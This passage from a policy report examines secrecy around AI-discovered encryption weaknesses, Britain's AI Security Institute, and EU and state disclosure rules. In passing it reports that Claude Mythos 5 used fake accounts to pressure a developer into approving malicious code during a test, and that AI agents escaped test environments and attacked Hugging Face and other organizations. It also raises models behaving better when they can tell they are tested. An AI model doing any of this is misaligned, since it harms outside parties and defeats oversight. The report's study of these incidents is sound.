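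When a company sends a finding to the NSA, the agency can classify its own analysis and the messages it sends to allies, but the company's own notes do not become government property. The NSA evidently classified something of this kind in 2026, because Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

A company researcher who wanted to publish would still face some legal risk. A 1950 statute makes it a crime for anyone to reveal classified information about the codes and ciphers that governments use. A prosecutor might argue that the statute covers a private finding once the NSA has classified the same facts. No court seems to have ruled on that argument in a case involving someone who made the discovery independently, and a judge might well reject it.

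The government can also gain control by agreement. A company that does research under a classified contract accepts the government's secrecy rules for that work. People who receive a security clearance sign a lifelong promise not to reveal classified information, and some also agree to submit their writing for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer, although the government did not claim that his book revealed classified information.

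Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the rule about ownership. Congress created a category called "restricted data" in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it rewrote in 1954. The category covers all data on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing the nuclear materials they need, and using those materials to produce energy, except data the government has removed from it. The definition does not depend on who produced the information. A physicist working alone at home could in principle create restricted data by having an idea, so people often call such information "born secret." In 2001 the Energy Department used the act to classify parts of a laser process for enriching uranium that a private Australian company, Silex, had developed.

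Patent law gives the government a narrower power over private work. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defense agencies can inspect patent applications that might harm national security if published. If an agency objects to publication, the Patent Office can order the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the government did not fund the work. Each order lasts up to a year and can be renewed, and the inventor can seek compensation. Several thousand orders are in force. But the power applies only if someone files for a patent, and mathematical methods are often impossible to patent on their own, so an AI company that found a weakness in a cipher would have little reason to file.

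### The hydrogen bomb article of 1979

The government's main attempt to enforce the born-secret rule against the press involved *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no access to classified information, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from published sources, factory tours and interviews. He wanted to show that nuclear secrecy mostly kept citizens from debating weapons policy. The Energy Department learned of his draft article early in 1979, declared that parts of it were restricted data and offered to rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

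The First Amendment creates a heavy presumption against prior restraints, which are court orders that stop publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Judge Robert Warren nonetheless granted an injunction in *United States v. Progressive* in March 1979. He distinguished the earlier case on two grounds. The Pentagon Papers were historical, whereas Morland's article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. Also, unlike in the earlier case, a statute allowed the government to seek an injunction.

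The secret leaked anyway. A researcher working for the defense found a report with similar information, declassified by mistake, in the Los Alamos laboratory's public library. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected documents about nuclear weapons, then described much of the same material in a letter to a senator, which a Madison newspaper printed on September 16, 1979. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

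No higher court has ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional as applied to private citizens. The government won in court but could not keep the information secret, because other people could assemble the same facts. Building a hydrogen bomb also requires rare materials and a large industry, so publishing the principle did not by itself give anyone a weapon. A mathematical attack on encryption needs only computers, which makes secrecy more valuable than it was for Morland's article but also makes independent discovery easier.

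### The NSA and academic cryptographers, 1977–1981

The other precedent is closer in subject. Until the mid-1970s, governments did nearly all serious research on codes. Then university researchers invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met communicate securely, and began publishing in a field the NSA regarded as its own.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a conference, to warn that publishing papers on cryptography or discussing them with foreigners might break arms export laws. The agency said that Meyer had acted alone. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology held back copies of the paper on RSA for some months while its lawyers considered the matter. Martin Hellman of Stanford presented two students' results himself, because the university's lawyers thought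 they could defend a professor more easily than a student. Nobody was prosecuted.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel undercut the threat in May 1978, when it concluded that using export rules to license the publication of cryptographic ideas would be an unconstitutional prior restraint. That same year, the NSA had secrecy orders placed on two patent applications: one for a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, and one for a voice scrambler by a group in Seattle. The inventors in both cases complained publicly, and the government withdrew the orders within months.

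Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, changed approach. He argued publicly that open research could damage both the agency's intelligence work and the security of American communications, and asked academics to help find a solution. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a study group that included NSA representatives. In 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, explaining its reasons as far as secrecy allowed, and an advisory committee would help settle disagreements, but authors could still publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented and argued that even voluntary review would harm the field.

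Some researchers took part and others ignored the system. The NSA asked for changes to only a small share of the papers it received, and the arrangement gradually lost importance as the field grew. Academic cryptography flourished and produced most of the encryption that now protects online banking. This outcome favors openness, though it is a little hard to weigh because any damage to the NSA's spying would be secret.

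### Who wants AI results kept secret

The NSA's draft rules, as Geo News describes them, go beyond the settlement of 1981. They could require people in the AI industry to hold US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. They could also let the agency see any significant finding in AI-assisted code-breaking first, and limit ordinary customers' use of commercial models to find weaknesses. The agency has shared the proposals with the companies. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them.

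These measures differ considerably in law. Limiting what a commercial model will do for customers restricts a product, and OpenAI and Anthropic say they are already adding such safeguards. Giving the NSA a first look at results resembles the voluntary review of 1981 if the company may publish afterwards, but becomes a licensing system if the NSA can block publication. A clearance requirement would reach furthest, because it would determine who may do the research at all. Clearances are common for private employees on government contracts, but officials have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

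Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast on December 6 that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to decide "who sees what when." Government control also serves the companies' own interests. An instruction to keep quiet protects them from blame if someone later misuses a method they could have published, and shared restrictions prevent a rival from gaining an advantage by ignoring them.

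Broader proposals would cover the methods for building powerful models as well as the results. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the companies' key technical insights were effectively national secrets. He wanted the researchers who knew them to hold security clearances and work in rooms built for classified material, partly as a step toward a wartime-style state project. The investor Marc Andreessen said in late 2024 that Biden administration officials had talked in a private meeting about classifying areas of mathematics used in AI, as earlier governments had done with nuclear physics. That is one side's account, and the administration never adopted such a policy.

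A true equivalent of restricted data for AI would need an act of Congress, because a president's classification order applies only to information the government owns, produces or controls. The drafters would also have trouble defining the category, because the mathematics behind an attack on encryption can overlap with number theory taught at university, while the nuclear category concerns weapons and a few rare materials.

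Without a new law, officials might use export controls, as they did in June with Mythos and Fable. Those controls can cover unpublished technical information, but they generally stop applying once it is public. They are therefore better suited to controlling which foreign employees see a result than to stopping a company from publishing it.

### How long a result can stay secret

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thinks the NSA's plan is "doomed to failure," in Geo News' summary, because foreign AI companies would be free to do the research that American ones could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. OpenAI and Anthropic say they made their discoveries separately, which supports his view.

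The history of cryptography is more mixed. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography in secret between 1970 and 1973, and American academics published their own version in 1976. But when IBM researchers discovered a powerful way of analyzing ciphers in 1974, they kept it secret at the NSA's request, and academics did not publish the technique until 1990. A secret can last a long time when few people are working on the problem. AI makes that much less likely, because a company with a strong model can set thousands of copies to work on it.

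A short delay could still be useful if defenders are replacing the weak encryption in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the middle of 2027, and other organizations will probably take longer. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If Anthropic had its result by October 2026, when it reportedly paused, a Chinese developer 90 days behind might be able to repeat it in January 2027, about five months before the companies' deadline. The lag in general ability is only a rough guide to when someone will solve a particular problem. Even so, to protect systems until that deadline, the secret would have to last longer than the usual gap between the two countries' models, and rivals can already learn from the NSA's public warning that there is something to find.

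The pause is also risky because American researchers who stop looking for weaknesses will not learn of the next one in time to warn anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that people come to trust cryptographic systems when those systems survive repeated attempts to break them. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Keeping a known method secret seems easier to defend than stopping the search for unknown ones.

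### What defenders need to know

A hospital or bank that must replace its encryption would like to know which systems to replace first. Soghoian argues that silence has left such organizations relying on rumors, and that panic could produce a rushed migration that disrupts important services. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who could correct the rumors are sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access to information about the biggest event of their careers if they spoke. This pressure keeps them silent without any formal classification, and no outside body reviews it.

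The NSA can answer that organizations should find their old encryption and replace it with the new standards, whatever the details of the weakness. This advice is fairly good for an organization that can replace everything within a year, but most cannot. The owner of 10,000 medical devices with fixed hardware needs to know whether the weakness affects those devices or only the hospital's website.

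The government could choose a middle option between full publication and silence: name the affected algorithms and roughly estimate the cost of an attack, but keep the method secret. Naming the algorithms would show attackers where to look. However, some people with contacts in government or industry have already publicly guessed which algorithms are affected, so attackers have a starting point while defenders lack an official answer. The case for naming the algorithms gets stronger as these guesses spread.

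Secrecy also makes it impossible to know whether the NSA had already found the weaknesses and kept them for spying, a possibility Soghoian raises. Soghoian thinks the Vulnerabilities Equities Process probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. If so, a rule that gave the NSA a first look would send these findings to an agency that can exploit them and has no established procedure for telling anyone else.

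### Researchers without clearances

The US government gives security clearances almost exclusively to American citizens, but AI companies employ foreign experts all over the world. Under the NSA's draft rules, the companies would have to seek exemptions or restrict key research to American staff. One of Reuters' sources said that classification could bar some foreign cryptographers from their own work. Projects like Anthropic's July benchmark, built with universities in Switzerland, Israel and Germany, could become difficult.

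A similar case began in 1986, when three Israeli researchers applied for an American patent on a way to prove one's identity without revealing a password. In January 1987 the Patent Office issued a secrecy order at the US Army's request, although the researchers had already described the method at conferences in several countries. Officials withdrew the order within days, reportedly with help from NSA staff who saw that it was absurd.

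Clearing more people would only partly solve the problem for American academics. Background investigations take months, and a professor who has learned a classified result may have to avoid publishing related work for fear of revealing it. A cleared panel of outside cryptographers could still help check the NSA's claims about how serious a weakness is, much as the 1981 study group wanted an advisory committee to mediate between authors and the agency.

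### The First Amendment

If the government ordered a company not to publish a mathematical result, a court would probably treat the order as a prior restraint. Officials could cite the *Progressive* injunction, but it came from a lower court and relied on a nuclear statute that has no counterpart for encryption. The 1978 Justice Department opinion would count against them.

In the 1990s, the government required a license to export encryption software and treated posting it online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. In 1999, a panel of federal appeals judges held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which set the ruling aside. The government relaxed most of the rules in 2000, before the courts reached a final decision.

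The government's argument would be strongest if the result were a working method for breaking encryption that millions of people still use, because the harm could be quick and hard to reverse. It would be much weaker if the result were a general theorem or showed only that a certain algorithm is less secure than people thought. A judge would also ask whether the information was still secret, as the *Progressive* case showed.

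The courts may never rule on this question. The companies paused at the NSA's request and chose to withhold their methods, so the government has not had to restrain anyone, and a company that agrees not to publish has no reason to sue. The people with the most reason to object are the companies' own researchers, who usually sign confidentiality agreements, and outside cryptographers, who have not seen the results and so cannot publish them.

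## Britain's AI Security Institute

The NCSC heard about the private encryption findings from its American partner. The British government gets much of its other knowledge of frontier models from its own AI Security Institute, which receives models directly from the companies. The institute is somewhere between CAISI and the NSA, because its testers work in a civilian ministry but have close ties to the intelligence services.

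### A civilian office with ties to GCHQ

Britain set up the institute in 2023, the year it hosted the first international AI safety summit. Ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, four months before the United States made a similar change. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the science ministry, so a minister answers for it. Like CAISI, it has no regulatory powers, and the leading companies voluntarily let it test their models.

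The NCSC is the defensive arm of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency. The institute works with the NCSC and contributes to other parts of government that do regulate, according to Transformer. Several of its leaders have also held other government roles. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025. A year later the director was Henry de Zoete, who had earlier advised Prime Minister Rishi Sunak on AI. In the summer of 2026 Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. CAISI's leaders had no comparable access when officials were deciding what to do about Mythos and Fable.

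The institute's budget, perhaps $80 million to $90 million a year, is far larger than CAISI's. Transformer put the institute's staff at more than three times CAISI's, which implies over 90 people. Bloomberg has called the institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

### What its tests have found

The institute measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. In May 2026 it published results for a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the model completed a range called The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and another, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

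Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the test proves that the ability exists but measures it only roughly. A rough estimate may be enough for a defender, because even at 7%, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of getting through at least once.

The newer version also did better than the one Anthropic had announced a month earlier. A government that tested a model once, shortly before launch, could therefore have outdated results within weeks.

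The institute's work also appears in system cards, the documents on capabilities and risks that developers publish with their models. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported the institute's cyber range tests alongside five other evaluations of hacking skill. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was better at hacking than Opus 4.8 but worse than Mythos 5. Such a conclusion is more credible when some of the evidence comes from testers outside the company.

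In another study, the AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. These findings can help governments decide how long to keep a closed model's capability quiet, since anyone may be able to download a similar model about half a year after its release.

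During one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Better training would be reassuring. If the newer models could instead tell they were being tested, their good behavior is weak evidence of what they will do after release.

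The developer had no part in the experiment, so the institute had to account for the incident itself. OpenAI's July test had ended in a break-in at Hugging Face, and tests run by a government office carry the same kind of risk. A public body that tests models able to act in the outside world needs containment at least as good as the companies', and someone to report to when that containment fails.

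### Who learns the results

The public gets summaries, scores and some full studies, such as the institute's research on how AI models persuade people, which appeared in *Science*. These publications became more valuable in June, when the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Since then, anyone who wanted a government's public account of an American model's hacking abilities has probably had to rely on the institute.

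Developers can get more detail from the institute, early enough to act on it. The institute was among the testers who tried to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch. A company can fix a weakness found at that stage before the public has the model, though it also decides how much to disclose in its system card.

Inside government, Leung's two jobs gave the institute direct access to the prime minister's office, and the NCSC can turn a finding into advice for hospitals or power companies. Ministers also hear from the intelligence services. In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) noted that the heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ had reportedly warned ministers that hostile states and terrorists were using AI to attack sensitive infrastructure. AI minister Kanishka Narayan was then preparing changes to a cybersecurity bill that would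 tighten the rules on reporting AI-related breaches. The changes were aimed at operators of critical infrastructure, who are likely to be the victims of an attack, and would not oblige an AI developer to tell the institute about a dangerous model.

GCHQ has the same conflict between spying and defense as the NSA. In 2018 it published its procedure for deciding whether to reveal software flaws, which favors telling the maker by default. The institute does no spying, so it has no direct use for a secret flaw. But if it passes a flaw to the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, the company that gave the institute its model has to trust GCHQ's procedure.

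Parliament can learn a fair amount about the institute in general but much less about particular tests. The House of Commons committee that covers science and technology can question the minister and the director, usually in public, but its members do not normally see classified material. The Intelligence and Security Committee sees classified material and oversees GCHQ, but it does not usually cover a testing office in the science ministry. A finding that combined the institute's test results with classified information from GCHQ could easily go without proper scrutiny from either committee.

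Freedom-of-information law similarly covers the science ministry but not GCHQ, and it exempts information that GCHQ supplied to other departments. Outsiders can therefore obtain less of the institute's work as it draws more on GCHQ's knowledge.

### Washington asks to go first

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model's hacking abilities as the strongest overall of any model the company had released. METR, an independent American evaluator, had done some external testing, but Britain's AI Security Institute had not. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that similar American organizations had received access. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

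The decision caused concern in the British government and at the institute, according to *Financial Times* sources cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described a fear in Britain that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier models.

The institute could presumably still use Fable 5.1, the public version, like any other customer, but that model's safeguards blocked many of the requests a tester would most want to try. The institute had lost early access and the less restricted version.

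An explanation emerged on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, so the request was almost certainly real.

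The American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners. The official added that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out." In June, however, British testers worked on Fable 5 before its launch, which is a little hard to reconcile with that claim. Perhaps American agencies had gone first then too, and the British wait was too short to prompt complaints.

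*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, observed that Executive Order 14409 already pointed in this direction. But the order limits the US government's head start to 30 days, while a request to wait until American testers have finished has no obvious limit.

Anthropic's response is clearer than OpenAI's. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5.1 restricted it to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was working with the government to add international partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico's assessment that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) took the request to cover Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on September 22. Neither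 company had confirmed that the request covered those models. There is no good public evidence that OpenAI withheld a model from the institute.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position and that American developers could again give the institute early access. Neither the companies nor the president's representatives had immediately commented, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). According to Butcher, the Telegraph credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan and said the decision restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Politico's report had not mentioned Google DeepMind, which is based in London, so it is uncertain whether the institute ever lost access to Google DeepMind's models.

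Anthropic's November system card for Mythos 5.2 had a section on the institute's testing, which appears in the contents list of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The institute was evidently working with Anthropic's most capable model again within about a month of the reversal.

### What a foreign recipient gains and risks

Early access mainly gives Britain time to fix software flaws. Its hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, and WannaCry showed how badly an unfixed flaw can hurt them. Early access also gives Britain its own evidence when the US government calls a model dangerous or safe. After the quarrel over Amazon's report on Fable, an allied government would have good reason to want such evidence.

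The United States also benefits from British testing, because flaws that British testers find in widely used software or in an American model's safeguards can be fixed for Americans too. That weakens the case for making the British wait. The case for delay is stronger for classified US networks, which may need urgent repairs before more people have the model. A short head start would be reasonable for that purpose if it had an end date.

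Sharing models with allies also raises the risk of theft. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that the AI companies themselves could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If Irving is right, withholding the models from the institute would do little to protect them, though he is not a neutral judge because he used to work there.

The main risk for Britain is that it can lose access through no decision of its own. The June export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had no reported exception for allied testers. In September, a request was apparently enough to interrupt access. The institute's existing memorandum of understanding with CAISI on sharing research and model testing did not prevent either interruption.

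An institute that depends on goodwill might also avoid embarrassing the companies or the White House. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring, although outsiders cannot know what the institute has chosen not to publish. Its disagreement with Anthropic about the newer models' behavior became public in the same month its access returned.

Britain could pass a law requiring developers to submit models before selling them there, and the EU already has legal powers over such companies. But developers might respond by launching later in Britain, and a British law could not force the US government to let an unreleased model leave the United States. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has instead promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common international safety standards. An agreement guaranteeing allied testers access by a fixed date would address the problem more directly.

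The institute's technical record is strong. It is harder to judge how much GCHQ's secret knowledge improves its tests, because the public evidence is mostly partnerships and people's former jobs. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that it would be good for the United States to be able to do what the British institute does. An American version would not need a foreign government's permission to see American models, but it would still need the companies' cooperation and a White House willing to listen to it.

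## Regulators in the European Union, California and New York

Britain's institute had no law to invoke when the White House asked companies to hold models back from it, but three other recipients do have one. The European Union's AI Office can fine a developer that refuses to answer its questions. California requires developers to report certain incidents to its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). From January 1, 2027, New York will require similar reports to a new office in its Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates the state's banks and insurers.

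| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| Recipient | AI Office | Cal OES | New office in DFS |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

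Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for a company the size of Alphabet. The state penalties are trivial for the largest developers, although a public finding that a company had hidden an incident could cost it much more.

### Reports to the AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It focuses mainly on general-purpose models with "systemic risk," meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The EU AI Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Under *Chapter V* of the Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. The Office can therefore learn about models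 that are still in training.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to test them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission, sets out the details. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta has not. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way to comply, and it can expect more questions.

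Signatories must send the Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the EU market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The report also covers how the company has used the model, including to develop other models, and how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months. The Commerce Department's abandoned reporting rule would also have covered plans for the next six months. But because the report is due only before launch, a company could send it the day before, leaving the Office no time for testing.

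The code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what the reports must contain, including the chain of events, the model's part in them and a root cause analysis. The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

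A company that doesn't yet know all of this must report what it knows and record what is missing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Arnold and Llerena objected that under the American state laws, a company may have to finish its investigation to find out whether it should have reported. The EU rule partly avoids this problem.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, request only the data they strictly need, and delete it once they no longer need it. Deleting the data guards against leaks but could make it harder for the AI Office to keep a long-term record of how models' abilities are changing. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that the article appears to balance companies' secrets against regulators' needs but fails to do so in practice.

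The Commission can exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed confidentiality arrangements with it. Neither CAISI nor Britain's AI Security Institute is a regulator, so this clause probably does not cover the two foreign offices best able to understand a test result. Article 78 still lets the Commission and member states issue warnings, so secrecy need not stop them from telling hospitals or power companies about a danger.

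### What the Office can compel

Developers have had to make most of these disclosures to the EU since August 2025, but the Office could enforce the rules only from August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

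Refusing to provide information or access is an offense in itself. Christoph puts the maximum fine for this at 1% of turnover, but the EU AI Act's *Article 101* sets it at the full 3%. The same maximum applies if a company intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Developers are much better protected in the EU than under Executive Order 14409. The Commission must send a company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. The closest precedent Christoph cites is the Commission's enforcement against large online platforms. It opened formal proceedings within months of gaining new powers but fined nobody in the first year, and Christoph leaves open whether the Office will move as promptly. The Commission can use this process to punish a company for hiding a dangerous capability,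 but the process is much too slow to be the first response to such a capability.

Fining a developer for failing to disclose something also depends on someone noticing the omission. The Office has opened a secure channel through which people who work with AI developers can report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

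### Who reads the reports

The AI Office employs more than 140 people. More than 40 of them work in its safety unit, and most of those have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave these figures to a Polish member of the European Parliament who had asked, after the revelations about Mythos, whether the EU had the skills to enforce its own rules (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

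That makes the safety unit somewhat larger than the whole of CAISI and about half the size of Britain's institute. But its staff must also check whether companies are complying with the law, which the testing institutes don't have to do. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford.

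Public evidence suggests that the AI Office did not get early access to Mythos. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission department that houses the Office. Virkkunen's reply to the parliamentary question pointed to August, when access to models would become mandatory "where necessary." The Office therefore had no right to demand Mythos when Anthropic announced it in April, and nobody has reported that Anthropic voluntarily gave it a copy. ENISA was a sensible choice for finding and fixing software flaws, but the offer left the body that would soon supervise Anthropic dependent on another agency's first-hand knowledge of the model.

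The new powers would not fully solve this problem. The EU's rules apply mainly to models on the European market, and Anthropic at first limited Mythos 5.1 to American organizations. The American government could also block access. Its June export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 would have covered EU officials. If the Commission had demanded access that month under powers like those it has now, Anthropic would have had to break either American or European law.

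### The inquiries into escaped agents

The Office faced its first real test in the summer, when AI agents broke out of their test environments. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and a Claude model that Anthropic was testing reached the internet and attacked three outside organizations. On July 31, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official said that day that the companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. If so, the Commission learned of the incidents before the leaders of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, who were still asking OpenAI for a briefing that day.

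The companies made these disclosures before the Office could penalize them for staying silent. They may have acted out of goodwill, or out of prudence because enforcement was only days away. Either way, they disclosed despite the prospect of fines, which people who prefer a recipient without enforcement powers might have expected to keep them silent.

On September 1 the Commission said it had sent questions to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that the Commission did not name the developers it had asked about safety, and that it had not questioned some that it was already in close contact with. Virkkunen said in October that the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.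 One question was whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

OpenAI and Anthropic received such requests too. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). This is probably the clearest evidence so far that the power to compel disclosure adds something to voluntary disclosure. CAISI lacks that power, so it could only have asked again in a similar position.

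On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches, including whether they had affected any organizations based in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

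### Whether testing is exempt as research

The companies may have a good defense, because the EU AI Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer puts it on the market or into service. Lawyers pointed out in October that both incidents happened during tests. The law's preamble extends the exemption to research aimed at making a product, so a company does not lose it merely by planning to sell the model.

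But Article 55 requires developers to address risks that may stem from a model's "development." The code calls for signatories to assess risks over the model's whole life, including before it reaches the market. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. One way to reconcile the two rules is to hold a company responsible for how it developed a model only if it sells the model. That would make sense in ordinary product law, but it works badly for a model that can do harm before anyone buys it.

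The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and the Commission would have a stronger case against OpenAI over GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on July 9, two days before the compromise of Hugging Face began. The exemption covers only testing "prior to" a model's release, so if GPT-5.6 was already on sale in Europe, the clause's wording does not cover further tests of it.

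Because Hugging Face's servers were real, the Commission might also cite a later sentence in the same paragraph of the law, which excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. But the law defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data on how a system performs at its intended task. An accidental escape from a simulation doesn't fit that definition well.

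A related dispute is whether the EU AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that it does once the company's staff in the EU use the model. He reasons that a company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use, and that the law's preamble treats a general-purpose model as being on the market once its developer builds it into such a system.

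The preamble also contains an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes much the same exception. A model that writes the training code for a company's next commercial model seems essential to a product, so Pistillo's reading could cover the internal use that worries governments most.

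A separate exemption covers models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo defines its limits using a distinction from EU chemicals law between small controlled experiments and product development. Under that distinction, a model deliberately trained to deceive so that researchers can study deception would be exempt, but a model that improves the company's training methods would not. Pistillo concedes that the boundary is blurry, because a scientific discovery about AI can end up in the next product. He also argues that the law doesn't cover testing done before any internal use, so his argument helps the Commission more with internal use than with the July escapes.

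Timing is another difficulty, because the escapes took place in July and the Commission's power to impose fines began in August. A company would surely object to a penalty that did not apply when the events occurred. An evasive answer to the October questions would be a new offense and much easier to punish.

If the courts read the exemption broadly, the AI Office could not require companies to report an escape by an unreleased model. It would depend on voluntary reports, much as Britain and CAISI do.

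### California's Office of Emergency Services

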